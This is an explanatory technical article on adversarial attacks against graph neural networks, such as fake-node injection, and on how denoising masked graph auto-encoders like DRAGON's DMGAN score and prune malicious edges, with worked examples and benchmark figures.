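# Denoising graph auto-encoders that remove malicious edges before a graph neural network makes predictions

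## How fake nodes mislead a graph neural network

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for data that form a network, such as accounts joined by payments or papers joined by citations. It classifies each node using a representation that combines the node's own features with those of its neighbours. Anyone who can attach a new node to an existing one can therefore change how the model classifies the existing one. A denoising graph auto-encoder defends against this. It is trained on a trusted graph to tell plausible edges from implausible ones, and it then deletes the implausible edges from each incoming graph before the classifier makes any prediction. Such a module is called a cleaner, or in many papers a "purifier". The edges it should delete are malicious edges, meaning any edge the attacker added, whether it joins a fake node to a real one or two real nodes.

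### One round of message passing

A graph with features consists of nodes, edges between pairs of nodes, and a list of numbers, called features, describing each node. Programs usually store the edges as an adjacency matrix $A$, a square table with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere, and the features as a table $X$ with one row per node. In a citation network, a node is a paper, an edge is a citation, and the features might record which words occur in the abstract. Node classification means predicting the missing labels, such as each paper's topic, when only some nodes are labeled. Fraud detection in transaction networks is the same task, but mistakes have more serious consequences.

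Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks*, write one layer of such a model as

$$h_v^{(k)} = \text{COMBINE}\big(h_v^{(k-1)},\ \text{AGGREGATE}(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in \mathcal{N}(v)\})\big)$$

where $h_v^{(0)}$ is the raw feature list of node $v$ and $\mathcal{N}(v)$ is the set of its neighbours. AGGREGATE pools the neighbours' representations into one vector, and COMBINE merges that vector with the node's own. This exchange is message passing. One layer reaches the immediate neighbours and $k$ layers reach everything within $k$ steps, after which a linear classifier turns the final representation into a label. In the graph convolutional network (GCN), one of the most popular designs, a layer takes something close to an average over the node and its neighbours, weighted by how many edges each has, then applies a learned matrix and a simple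 non-linear function.

Suppose every node in a graph has a single feature between −0.94 and 0.94, and a classifier averages each node's feature with those of its neighbours. It predicts class A if the average is positive and class B if it is negative. The target node has the feature 0.4, and its three real neighbours have 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6. These four values sum to 1.8 and average 0.45, so the classifier predicts class A. An attacker then links two fake nodes to the target and gives each the lowest feature allowed, −0.94. The sum falls to −0.08 and the average over six nodes to about −0.01, so the prediction changes to class B. The attacker did this without altering the target's feature or its real neighbours. One fake node would not have been enough, because the average would still have been 0.17.

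A target with ten genuine neighbours and the same starting average would have needed six. A higher degree, meaning more edges, therefore gives a node some protection. *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) tested this on a citation network of 659,574 papers. It sorted the test nodes into groups by degree and attacked each group with up to 500 fake nodes, using TDGIA, an attack that places its nodes beside structurally weak targets. The model was an undefended graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Its accuracy fell from 59.9% to 42.4% on the low-degree group, with about two edges per node, but only from 75.8% to 75.0% on the high-degree group, with about thirteen.

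### What the attacker may do

In a graph injection attack, the attacker adds new nodes and chooses their features and edges, but leaves the existing graph unchanged. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, represent this by adding rows and columns to the original adjacency matrix without changing its existing entries. An edge modification attack instead adds or deletes edges between existing nodes, and some attackers also alter existing features.

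Injection is the more realistic threat in many settings. In an online marketplace, for example, Dai and colleagues note that changing the existing network means hacking servers or other people's accounts, while registering new accounts is easy. Injection is also the stronger attack in theory. Chen and colleagues prove, for a simplified GCN without its non-linear functions and without any defence, that the best injection attack does at least as much damage as the best modification attack on an equal or smaller budget. Their construction replaces each edge that a modification attack would add between nodes $u$ and $v$ with a fake node $w$ joined to both. The attacker first sets the features of $w$ so that the prediction for $u$ is the same as it would be with the added edge. The attacker can then adjust $w$ further to do more damage, whereas a modification attacker has to work with the existing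 nodes.

The timing of the attack matters just as much for the defender. A poisoning attack corrupts the graph used to train the model, while an evasion attack corrupts the graph given to the trained model. Zheng and colleagues find the usual poisoning set-up rather artificial because it requires the attacker to keep the corrupted graph close to the original. They point out that a defender who has the original can train on it, and a defender who doesn't has nothing to compare the corrupted graph with.

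Their benchmark therefore uses evasion, and most later work on learned cleaners inherits its rules. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the model, $\mathcal{G}$ the clean graph and $\mathcal{G}'$ the attacked one. The attacker's objective is

$$\max_{\mathcal{G}'}\ \big|\arg\max \mathcal{M}(\mathcal{G}') \neq \arg\max \mathcal{M}(\mathcal{G})\big|$$

or in words, to change the predicted class of as many nodes as possible. Three limits apply for injection: a maximum number of fake nodes, a maximum number of edges for each, and a range that their features may not leave. The −0.94 in the invented case is the benchmark's own limit for its smallest citation network, grb-cora, after rescaling. The next table gives the budgets for attacks on the full test set, which holds 30% of the nodes. The last column multiplies fake nodes by edges per node and divides by the number of genuine edges.

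| Dataset | Nodes | Genuine edges | Fake nodes allowed | Edges per fake node | Malicious edges, at most, relative to genuine ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grb-cora | 2,680 | 5,148 | 60 | 20 | 23% |
| grb-citeseer | 3,191 | 4,172 | 90 | 20 | 43% |
| grb-flickr | 89,250 | 449,878 | 600 | 100 | 13% |
| grb-reddit | 232,965 | 11,606,919 | 1,500 | 200 | 3% |
| grb-aminer | 659,574 | 2,878,577 | 1,500 | 100 | 5% |

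These budgets allow few fake nodes (about 2% on grb-cora) but a larger share of fake edges. If the attacker spread all 1,200 edges evenly over the 804 test nodes of grb-cora, each test node would gain about 1.5 malicious edges on top of an average of 3.2 genuine ones. A node with three real neighbours and two fake ones is therefore a plausible case.

The attacker in this benchmark knows the whole graph and all labels except those of the test nodes, but does not know the model or its defence. The attacker therefore uses a transfer attack, which means training a substitute model, computing the attack against it and applying the result to the real model. Zheng and colleagues used a plain GCN as the substitute throughout. They add that defenders should not rely on secrecy, and that a good defence should remain partly effective when the attacker knows something about it.

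The defender may use any method and trains on a clean graph that excludes the test nodes. At test time, the defender receives the attacked graph without being told which nodes or edges are new. The injection scenario comes from the 2020 KDD Cup, where the test nodes were visible during training, so a defender could memorise the real nodes and treat every unfamiliar node as fake. The benchmark corrects this flaw by adding legitimate new nodes together with the injected ones, so the defender has to tell them apart.

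### Homophily, and why attacks tend to damage it

Homophily is the tendency of linked nodes to share labels or have similar features. Papers cite papers on the same topic, and most graph neural networks work as well as they do because averaging over like-minded neighbours removes noise. Since an attacker does not have all the labels, Chen and colleagues measure homophily from features alone. For a node $u$ with degree $d_u$ they take

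$$h_u = \text{sim}(r_u, X_u), \qquad r_u = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u}} \sum_{v \in \mathcal{N}(u)} \frac{X_v}{\sqrt{d_v}}$$

where $X_u$ is the node's own feature vector, $r_u$ pools the features of its neighbours and sim is a similarity measure such as the cosine of the angle between two vectors. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. In the invented case, with all neighbours weighted equally, the attack takes the target's homophily from 1 to −1.

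That drop occurs because each malicious edge adds one term to an average, and a term moves the average furthest when it lies far from the existing terms. An attacker who can add only a few edges will therefore push the fake features away from the target's. Chen and colleagues prove a version of this for the fake node $w$ in their construction, showing that its similarity to the target never rises as the attacker improves its features in gradient steps. When they plotted the homophily of all nodes before and after an attack, injection produced a separate group of nodes outside the normal range, while modification shifted the distribution only slightly.

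Modification attacks show the same tendency less strongly. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* that the attacks of the time mostly added edges rather than removing them, and that the added edges mostly connected nodes with different features and labels. In one example, Nettack, an attack that edits the surroundings of one chosen node, targeted a paper with three citations in the Cora-ML network. It removed the paper's edge to a fairly similar paper and added edges to two papers that shared no features with it.

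The argument of the last few paragraphs is much weaker if an attacker accepts doing less damage in order to make the fake nodes resemble their targets. Early attackers had no reason to do this, and the first cleaning methods relied on the difference between fake nodes and their targets.

### Rules written by hand

The simplest cleaner compares the two ends of every edge and cuts the edge if they have too little in common. For features that only record whether a word is present, Wu and colleagues use the Jaccard similarity

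$$J_{u,v} = \frac{M_{11}}{M_{01} + M_{10} + M_{11}}$$

where $M_{11}$ counts the words present in both papers and $M_{01}$ and $M_{10}$ count those present in only one. Two abstracts of twenty distinct words each, four of them shared, score 4/36, or 0.11. For continuous features the formula does not apply directly, and the experiments in *GANI* (2022) use cosine similarity in its place.

Wu and colleagues report that this pruning stops targeted attacks without lowering the accuracy of the GCN. But in their example, the "similar" neighbour that Nettack removed had a similarity score of only 0.113 and the two malicious neighbours had zero, so the threshold has to fit into the narrow gap between them. Pruning would also remove a genuine citation between two papers that use different vocabulary.

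They also tested a method that relied less on fixed rules, using a single node. After a Nettack attack, the GCN misclassified the node with a confidence of 0.998. They then trained the edge weights along with the model's other parameters, starting from the attacked graph, and the GCN classified the node correctly with a confidence of 0.912. A result on one node is weak evidence, but it was an early sign that a model could learn which edges to rely on.

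Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues, in *All You Need Is Low (Rank)* (2020), examine the adjacency matrix as a whole rather than the similarity between neighbours. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into a sum of simple patterns, each with a singular value that gives its strength. The strong patterns describe broad structure such as communities. Nettack changes only a few edges around one node, so its changes appear almost entirely in the weak patterns. The defender keeps the $r$ strongest patterns, rebuilds the graph from them, does the same for the features, and trains the GCN on the result. On the CiteSeer citation network, this cut Nettack's success rate from 98% to 36%.

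The same paper gives a rule for when the low-rank defence should work. Nettack makes $d+2$ changes around a target of degree $d$, and together these have a leading singular value of $\sqrt{d+2}$. The defence removes them if the smallest singular value it keeps is larger than that. For a target with three edges, the threshold is about 2.2. An injected node with twenty edges has the same star shape and, by the same formula, a value of about 4.5, and the benchmark allows sixty such nodes on grb-cora. The defence was built for small edits around one target, so there is little reason to expect it to work against this attack. *Mitigating Emergent Robustness Degradation While Scaling Graph Learning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that it copes with mild injection but deteriorates as the number of fake nodes grows.

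GNNGuard moves the similarity rule inside the classifier. Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGUARD*, compute the cosine similarity between the current representations of a node and each neighbour, at every layer, and turn these values into weights that share out the node's attention among its neighbours. Suspicious neighbours get small weights. If a small learned function of an edge's weights falls below a threshold set by the user, the edge gets weight zero. Because sudden changes to the graph between layers can make training unstable, each layer also keeps part of the previous layer's weights:

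$$\omega_{uv}^{k} = \beta\,\omega_{uv}^{k-1} + (1-\beta)\,\hat{\alpha}_{uv}^{k}$$

Here $\hat{\alpha}$ is the new weight after pruning, $\omega$ is the weight the layer applies, and $\beta$, which the model learns, sets how much of the previous layer's weight to keep. Parts of GNNGuard are therefore learned from data, but the principle that similar nodes belong together is built in. For graphs where neighbours normally differ, GNNGuard compares the nodes' structural roles instead.

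The similarity rule works very well against ordinary injection attacks. Chen and colleagues found that these attacks did little or no damage when GNNGuard was in place, while modification attacks still changed some predictions. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, a graph attention network with GNNGuard scored 65.67% on the full grb-cora test set under each of five attacks, so the attacks evidently had no effect. But the same kind of network scored about 85% under those attacks when its training included simulated injections and it had no cleaner. The similarity rule may have removed many genuine edges along with the malicious ones. The two networks also differed in depth and learning rate, so accuracy alone cannot show how much of the gap the rule caused.

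Low-rank reconstruction also takes a lot of memory, because the result has a non-zero entry for nearly every pair of nodes, whether or not they share an edge. At four bytes per entry, it needs about 32 GB for grb-flickr, 217 GB for grb-reddit and 1.7 TB for grb-aminer, while a plain list of the edges in grb-reddit takes less than a quarter of a gigabyte. Zheng and colleagues count both the SVD defence and GNNGuard as unable to scale because they calculate on dense matrices. Yuan and colleagues report that both run out of memory on the three larger datasets, particularly with a 32 GB graphics card. High memory use is inherent in the SVD defence, but for the similarity rules it looks more like a matter of implementation, since one comparison per existing edge would be enough.

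### From a fixed rule to a learned one

These early cleaners all come from the poisoning setting, where the defender never sees a clean graph. Zhang and Zitnik explain that they would like to match the predictions of a model trained on the clean graph, but since nobody has that graph, they rely on the assumption that similar nodes link to each other. In the evasion setting, the defender does have a clean graph, and every genuine edge in it is an example of what an edge in that network looks like.

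Chen and colleagues make modest use of this in their theory. In one of their proofs, the defender sets its threshold to the lowest similarity between any two nodes that share an edge in the clean graph. Only the threshold comes from the graph, while the similarity measure is chosen in advance. DRAGON, the 2024 defence by Yuan and colleagues, goes much further. It trains an auto-encoder on the clean graph to learn how nodes connect, so the measure of an edge's plausibility also comes from the data.

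## Learning the structure of a clean graph by predicting hidden edges

An auto-encoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. Its encoder turns the input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and its decoder uses that list to approximate the input. Training adjusts both parts to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the approximation is from the original. The training data needs no labels because the input is also the correct answer.

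A network that copied every possible input would be useless here because it would not have learned which inputs are normal. One way to prevent this is to make the representation much smaller than the input, so it can hold only patterns that recur across the data. Another is to damage the input, for instance by blanking out part of it, and train the network to recover the original. Either kind of network, trained on normal data, tends to reconstruct normal inputs well and unusual ones badly, so engineers also use auto-encoders to detect anomalies. A cleaner applies the same idea to edges. If the network has learned which nodes tend to link in the clean graph, it should give a low score to an edge that doesn't fit.

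### Reconstructing a visible graph

Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Variational Graph Auto-Encoders*, proposed the design that later graph auto-encoders build on. The encoder is a two-layer GCN that gives each node $i$ a list of 16 numbers, $z_i$. The decoder multiplies the lists of two nodes entry by entry, adds up the results and turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

$$\hat{A}_{ij} = \sigma(z_i^\top z_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

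With two numbers per node instead of 16, nodes at (1, 2) and (2, 1) have a sum of 4 and a score of 0.98, while nodes at (1, 2) and (−2, 0) have a sum of −2 and a score of 0.12. This decoder has no parameters to learn, so the encoder must learn to give linked nodes representations that point in similar directions.

In the variational version, the encoder produces a mean and a spread for each of the 16 numbers, and the decoder uses values drawn at random from these distributions. A penalty in the loss keeps the distributions close to a standard bell curve. Kipf and Welling also tested a version without the randomness, which DRAGON's cleaner omits too.

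They trained both versions on three citation networks after removing 15% of the citations, two thirds of them for the final test. The models then had to score the removed citations higher than randomly chosen pairs of unlinked papers. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a real edge scores higher than a non-edge, so guessing gives 50%. On Cora, the plain version reached 91.0% and the variational one 91.4%. On PubMed, the plain version did better, with 96.4% against 94.4%.

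A good part of this performance came from the node features. Without them, the plain version's AUC fell to 84.3% on Cora and 82.2% on PubMed. This matters for a defence because an attacker who injects fake nodes chooses their features, and so controls much of the evidence this kind of model relies on.

### Why hiding edges helps

When Kipf and Welling train their graph auto-encoder, the encoder passes messages along the same edges that the decoder has to reconstruct. Suppose two nodes have no neighbours except each other, and their features are 0.8 and −0.6. One GCN layer averages each node with its neighbour, so both end up with 0.1. The edge has made their representations identical, so the decoder can easily predict that edge. The model can therefore reconstruct edges well while learning little about whether two nodes with those features would normally link. An edge added by an attacker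 mixes the features of its two ends in the same way.

*What's Behind the Mask* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) analyses a more general form of this problem and proposes MaskGAE, a masked graph auto-encoder. At every training step, MaskGAE removes a random subset of the edges. The encoder processes the remaining edges, and the decoder has to predict the removed ones. Language models such as BERT learn in a similar way, by predicting words hidden in a sentence.

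Their argument uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let $U$ and $V$ be the neighbourhoods of two linked nodes, out to $k$ steps, and let $T$ be the information that some later task needs. Li and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimising the ordinary auto-encoder loss has the same solution as maximising $I(U;V)$, the information that the two neighbourhoods share. But not all of the shared information is useful, as the following identity makes clear:

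$$I(U;T) = I(U;V) + I(U;T \mid V) - I(U;V \mid T)$$

The left side is what a neighbourhood reveals about the task. The last term is information that the two neighbourhoods share but the task does not need. If that term is large, a model can score well in training and still have learned little of use. There is good reason to expect it to be large, because the neighbourhoods of linked nodes overlap, and every node in the overlap contributes its features to both sides whether or not they matter. Li and colleagues prove a lower bound on this redundant information, proportional to

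$$\frac{\left(\mathbb{E}[N_{uv}]\right)^2}{N_k}\,\gamma^2$$

where $N_{uv}$ is the number of nodes in the overlap, $N_k$ is an upper limit on the size of a neighbourhood and $\gamma$ is the variance of the features. Hiding edges reduces the overlap and therefore the bound.

This proof doesn't fully establish that masking works. It shows that masking reduces the lower bound on redundancy, but the redundancy itself may not fall. It also assumes that features are independent of the graph's structure, whereas homophily means that they are closely related. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can become trivial when features depend on structure. Their measurements are stronger evidence. The next table gives the average share of nodes common to the two-step neighbourhoods of two linked nodes, followed by results on two tasks. "Scattered" means that MaskGAE hides each edge independently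 with a probability of 70%. "Paths" means that it hides runs of adjacent edges.

| | No masking | Scattered | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared nodes, Cora | 63.43% | 31.74% | 26.97% |
| Shared nodes, CiteSeer | 71.93% | 33.01% | 17.05% |
| Edge prediction (AUC), Cora | 91.09% | 96.42% | 96.45% |
| Edge prediction (AUC), CiteSeer | 90.52% | 98.02% | 97.87% |
| Node classification accuracy, Cora | 74.90% | 83.77% | 84.30% |
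| Node classification accuracy, CiteSeer | 65.60% | 72.94% | 73.80% |

Masking cuts the overlap by at least half, and performance on both tasks improves a great deal. But masking may not explain the whole improvement, because MaskGAE also adds a decoder with its own parameters and an additional loss, and Li and colleagues took the plain auto-encoder's edge-prediction scores from earlier papers. Their test of how many edges to hide is a cleaner comparison. Classification accuracy improved as they hid more edges, up to about 70% of them, and then declined.

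They also attribute the good results on edge prediction to the fact that the edges to be predicted are missing from the graph in both training and testing. A defender's cleaner, however, receives a graph that already contains the suspicious edges, so this advantage does not automatically carry over.

### Scattered edges or whole paths

MaskGAE hides a path by taking a random walk. It chooses a starting node, called a root, then repeatedly moves to a random neighbour of the current node and hides every edge it crosses. A walk from A to B to C to D hides three edges in a row. Walks can double back, so a three-step walk sometimes hides only one or two edges.

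MaskGAE hides paths because a single hidden edge is often easy to guess from the edges around it. For example, suppose three papers, A, B and C, all cite one another and have no other neighbours. If MaskGAE hides only the edge between A and B, both papers still have C as a neighbour. After one round of averaging, the representations of A and B both contain C's features, which is a strong hint that A and B are connected. If MaskGAE hides the path from A through B to C, B has no visible neighbours. The model then has to predict the edge between A and B by comparing B's own features with the average of A's and C's. Without a shared neighbour to rely on, it has to learn which kinds of paper cite each other.

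Scattered masking at a rate of 70% often produces the same situation by chance, because after it hides one edge of the triangle, it hides each other edge with a probability of 70%. The two methods therefore differ in degree. In the table above, path masking reduces the overlap further, especially on CiteSeer, but Li and colleagues did not fix the number of hidden edges in this comparison. Their path setting starts walks from 70% of the nodes, which is different from hiding 70% of the edges. Some of the extra reduction could come from hiding more edges rather than from hiding consecutive ones.

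The edge-prediction results matter most for a cleaner, and they show practically no benefit from hiding paths. Hiding paths raises the score by 0.03 points on Cora and lowers it by 0.15 points on CiteSeer. It improves node classification by between half a point and one point on the two networks. Li and colleagues suggest this is because locally related edges are harder to infer from what remains visible. That may well be right, but a cleaner doesn't classify nodes, and these experiments involve no attacks.

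Researchers have more recently questioned whether masks should be random. In *Self-supervised Masked Graph Autoencoder via Structure-aware Curriculum* (2025), Li, Wang and colleagues object that existing masked auto-encoders ignore how hard each hidden edge is to recover, although easy and hard edges often affect the model differently. They propose a curriculum, or planned progression of difficulty, based on the graph's structure. *EdgeMask-DG* (2026) chooses its masks adversarially. It is not an auto-encoder, and it trains classifiers to keep working on graphs from a different source. On a version of Cora built to test this, it raised worst-case accuracy from the previous best of 74.2% to 78.0%. This result makes it plausible that a cleaner would also learn more from carefully chosen masks, but a change of source is a different problem from an attacker who adds edges on purpose.

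### How DRAGON trains its cleaner

DRAGON's cleaner is called DMGAN, which is short for denoise masked graph auto-encoder and does not refer to a generative adversarial network (GAN). Yuan and colleagues take most of its design from MaskGAE, including path masking, and train it on the clean graph before any attack.

The first step is to hide part of the graph, for which Yuan and colleagues use a mask rate of 0.7, one walk per root node and a walk length of 3. In MaskGAE, the corresponding 0.7 is the share of nodes that become roots. If DMGAN does the same, the share of edges it hides depends heavily on the dataset. In grb-cora, walks from 70% of the 2,680 nodes would take about 5,600 steps, more than the graph's 5,148 edges. Because walks overlap and double back, a fair number of edges would stay visible, but most nodes would lose some. In grb-reddit, the same settings would give about 489,000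 steps in a graph with 11.6 million edges, so they could hide at most about 4% of them. The training graph excludes the test nodes and is somewhat sparser, which raises this figure a little. A node with a hundred neighbours would keep nearly all of them. The model would still have to predict edges that the encoder cannot use, but the argument about overlapping neighbourhoods is much weaker in a graph this dense.

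Next, the encoder computes a representation $h_i$ of 128 numbers for every node, using only the visible edges. DMGAN's encoder has a single GCN layer, so each representation depends only on the node's own features and those of its immediate visible neighbours. Yuan and colleagues chose a simple model so that it would run on large graphs. During training they use a dropout rate of 0.8, setting a randomly chosen 80% of the values to zero at each step. This high rate makes it hard for the model to depend on a handful of features.

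The edge decoder then scores pairs of nodes:

$$s_{ij} = \text{sigmoid}\big(\text{MLP}(h_i \circ h_j)\big)$$

Here $\circ$ multiplies the two representations entry by entry, MLP is a small two-layer neural network, and the sigmoid is the function $\sigma$ from Kipf and Welling's decoder. Their decoder adds up the entries of the product with equal weight. The MLP can learn to weight them differently, or to treat opposite signs in some entry as normal for an edge. For example, if the representations are (2, −1) and (1, −3), their product is (2, 3). Kipf and Welling's decoder would add these to get 5, while the MLP could ignore the 3 if the second entry were irrelevant to which nodes are linked.

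In principle, this makes DMGAN more flexible than a similarity rule such as GNNGuard's, which always favours nodes that resemble each other. It is less clear how flexible DMGAN is in practice. Li and colleagues list the homophily assumption as a limitation of MaskGAE, because their theory depends on it and it does not hold in graphs where linked nodes usually have different labels. DMGAN uses the same kind of encoder, which combines each node's information with its neighbours' before the decoder compares nodes.

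A separate MLP, the degree decoder, takes a node's representation and predicts how many of that node's edges the mask has hidden. Like the hidden edges themselves, this number is known from the masking, so it requires no manual labeling. In MaskGAE, this extra task is meant to stop the encoder from focusing only on which nodes are close to each other and neglecting other information about structure.

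### The two losses

Let $E_m$ be the set of hidden edges and $E_n$ a set of non-edges, which are pairs of nodes sampled from those that share no edge in the training graph. The edge loss is a cross-entropy, a standard penalty for predictions between 0 and 1:

$$L_e = -\frac{1}{|E_m|}\sum_{(u,v)\in E_m} \log s_{uv} \;-\; \frac{1}{|E_n|}\sum_{(u',v')\in E_n} \log\left(1 - s_{u'v'}\right)$$

A hidden edge with a score of 0.9 adds $-\log 0.9$, or 0.105, to the edge loss. A non-edge with a score of 0.2 adds $-\log 0.8$, or 0.223. If these were the only two pairs, the edge loss would be 0.329. The loss rises steeply for confident mistakes, so a hidden edge with a score of 0.01 adds 4.6. Without the non-edges, the model could reduce its loss to almost zero by giving every pair a score close to 1.

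Sampling non-edges also greatly reduces computation. A decoder that scores every entry of the adjacency matrix, as Kipf and Welling's does, would compute about 435 billion scores for grb-aminer. A training step needs fewer than three million with path masking at DMGAN's settings and MaskGAE's ratio of one non-edge per hidden edge. The cleaner's memory use therefore grows in proportion to the numbers of nodes and edges, unlike that of the low-rank defence and GNNGuard's dense calculations.

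The degree loss is the average squared error of the degree decoder over the set $V_m$ of nodes in the masked part of the graph:

$$L_d = \frac{1}{|V_m|}\sum_{v\in V_m} \left(\text{MLP}(h_v) - \deg(v)\right)^2$$

where $\deg(v)$ is the number of hidden edges at node $v$. If the mask has hidden two edges of a node and the decoder predicts 1.5, the cost is 0.25.

Yuan and colleagues combine the two losses using a weight $\alpha$, for which they tested values from 0 to 0.02. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of the classifier that receives the cleaned graph. DPMoE, DRAGON's own classifier, adds random noise to protect its predictions.

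| Weight $\alpha$ | 0 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMGAN with an ordinary classifier | 48.31 | 48.63 | 48.56 | 48.48 | 48.41 |
| DMGAN with DPMoE | 51.63 | 52.02 | 51.90 | 51.88 | 51.87 |

The caption of this test gives the total loss as $L_d + \alpha L_e$, which is hard to believe. With that loss, setting $\alpha = 0$ would train the model only to predict degrees. The edge decoder would keep its random starting values, and the cleaner would delete edges more or less arbitrarily. Yet accuracy at $\alpha = 0$ is only a third of a point below the best result.

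The loss in MaskGAE has the weight on the other term:

$$L = L_e + \alpha L_d$$

Li and colleagues tried a similar range of $\alpha$ there, from 0 to 0.01. DRAGON's results also support this version. In a separate experiment on grb-flickr, Yuan and colleagues trained DMGAN with the edge loss alone and then with both losses. Under the lightest attack, the ordinary classifier scored 48.3% with the edge loss alone and 48.6% with both, and DPMoE scored 51.6% and 52.0%. After rounding, these four numbers match the columns for $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.005$. The two terms are almost certainly swapped in the caption, and $\alpha$ weights the degree loss.

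A small weight makes sense for this term because the squared error has no upper limit, and one node with many edges can dominate it. If the mask hides 50 edges of a node and the decoder predicts 10, that node alone adds 1,600 to the loss, while a typical edge adds less than 1. At $\alpha = 0.005$, the same error still adds 8 before averaging over the nodes. In the earlier two-edge example, including the degree loss for the one node whose degree was off by 0.5 would raise the total only from 0.329 to 0.330.

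The test mainly shows that the exact value of $\alpha$ matters little. The ordinary classifier's results all lie within 0.32 points of each other. For comparison, an undefended graph attention network on the same dataset and attack had a standard deviation of 2.6 points over five runs. The degree loss makes more difference under heavier attacks, which this test does not cover.

### What a score means

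After training, a score of 0.9 does not mean that two nodes have a 90% chance of sharing an edge. The edge loss gives the hidden edges as a group the same weight as the non-edges as a group, although almost all pairs of nodes in a real graph are non-edges. For a model flexible enough to reach the minimum of this loss, the score of a pair would be

$$s^*_{ij} = \frac{p_{\text{edge}}(i,j)}{p_{\text{edge}}(i,j) + p_{\text{random}}(i,j)}$$

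where $p_{\text{edge}}$ is how often a pair with such representations occurs among the hidden edges and $p_{\text{random}}$ is how often it occurs among the sampled non-edges. A score of 0.9 therefore means that pairs like this one are nine times as common among edges as among random non-edges. In grb-cora, only about 0.14% of all pairs share an edge, so a pair drawn at random that scored 0.9 would have a chance of roughly 1.3% of being linked. This is no defect in a model that only has to compare edges with each other. But it does mean that DMGAN learns to distinguish genuine edges from random pairs, whereas a defender needs to distinguish them from malicious edges. At no point does the training include an attack.

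How much this matters depends on which edges the attacker adds. Suppose a citation network has seven topics of equal size, and 80% of its citations join papers on the same topic, compared with one in seven random pairs. A model that had learned only to recognise topics would give every pair on the same topic a score of $0.80/(0.80+0.14)$, or 0.85, and every pair on different topics a score of $0.20/(0.20+0.86)$, or 0.19. It would do far better than chance, and it would catch an attacker who links a fake biology paper to a real physics paper. But it would miss a fake physics paper linked to a real one, which would score 0.85 like a genuine citation within a topic. The fifth of genuine citations that join different topics would score 0.19, the same as the link between the fake biology paper and the real physics paper.

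DMGAN can learn finer distinctions than topic, since its representations have 128 entries and the decoder can combine them freely. However, random pairs provide only limited training in these distinctions. Most are easy to reject because the papers have little in common, and once the model rejects them with confidence, they contribute almost nothing to the loss. Unlinked papers that look as if they should be linked are harder to reject, but they are rare in a random sample.

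An attacker can also create fake nodes unlike anything in the clean graph by pushing many of their features to the edge of the allowed range. Training does not determine how the decoder should score these nodes' edges. It may well give them low scores, as a defender would hope, but a neural network can also be confidently wrong on inputs far from its training data. One way to give the model some examples of edges that do not belong is to train it on graphs with deliberately inserted edges, as the later cleaner GPR-GAE does.

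## Scoring and pruning the edges of an attacked graph

Training fixes DMGAN's parameters, and from then on the defender runs it on each incoming graph. The encoder takes the whole attacked graph, fake nodes included, and computes a representation for every node. The edge decoder then gives each edge a score between 0 and 1. DMGAN keeps the edges that the decoder "reconstructs" and passes the graph made up of those edges to the classifier. In symbols, it keeps

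$$E_r = \{(i,j) \in E' : s_{ij} \ge \tau\}$$

where $E'$ is the set of edges in the attacked graph, $s_{ij}$ is the score and $\tau$ is a cut-off. Yuan and colleagues do not write out the cut-off, but turning a score into a decision requires some rule of this kind.

Since $E_r$ is a subset of $E'$, DMGAN can only delete edges. It cannot restore a genuine edge that an attacker has removed, but this does not weaken its defense against injection attacks, which remove no edges. The degree decoder has no stated role at this stage and affects pruning only through its effect on the encoder during training.

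In their slides, Yuan and colleagues trace the idea to masked auto-encoders for images, which fill in the hidden parts of a picture with plausible content that may differ from the original. This property is a limitation when removing malicious edges, because DMGAN keeps any edge that fits the patterns of the clean graph, including one that an attacker added.

### Edges rather than nodes

DMGAN never classifies a node as fake, so an injected node stays in the graph and becomes harmless only if the cleaner deletes all its edges to real nodes. If the node has twenty such edges and the cleaner deletes seven, it still sends messages to thirteen real nodes.

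Deleting seven of a fake node's twenty edges protects the seven nodes that lose their link to it, but can make the attack slightly worse for the other thirteen. A GCN gives a neighbour's message less weight the more edges either node has, so each remaining edge gains about 22% in weight. DRAGON's own classifier uses attention layers, which do not weight neighbours this way, so the effect matters mainly when DMGAN cleans the graph for another model.

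Deleting whole nodes would avoid the problem, but mistakes would do more harm, because wrongly deleting a node also removes all its genuine edges. Yuan and colleagues tried this on grb-flickr with CoLA, a detector of anomalous nodes. Without any attack, accuracy was 38.2%, compared with 50.0% for an undefended graph attention network. Under the lightest attack, it was 25.7%, compared with 47.8%. They infer from CoLA's detection score of 0.751 that it would mislabel about a quarter of the nodes. That is right only if the score is an accuracy and not an AUC, but the measured drop in accuracy doesn't depend on it.

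### What can expose an injected node

An attacker trying to do the most damage tends to give the fake nodes unusual features. The main attack in DRAGON's experiments is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves each feature a small step in the direction that increases a substitute model's error. Yuan and colleagues ran it for 1,000 steps of 0.01. On grb-cora, where features lie between −0.94 and 0.94, 188 steps can cross the whole range. Many features of a fake node can therefore end up at the limits, which would be rare for a real paper.

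A fake node with ordinary features can also be detected by its choice of neighbours. DMGAN's training is most directly relevant to this signal, because the edge decoder compares pairs of nodes. This is also the only signal that can differ among the twenty edges of one fake node, since the node's features and degree are the same for all of them.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TopFeaRe*, measured how Metattack, an edge modification attack, changes a graph. Feature differences between linked nodes grew. The rank of the adjacency matrix, which is its number of independent rows, also rose as the attack grew stronger on all three citation networks they examined. But rank is a property of the whole graph, so it might indicate tampering without identifying the malicious edges. It would be even less informative about node injection, because an honest new node also adds a row to the matrix and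 can raise its rank.

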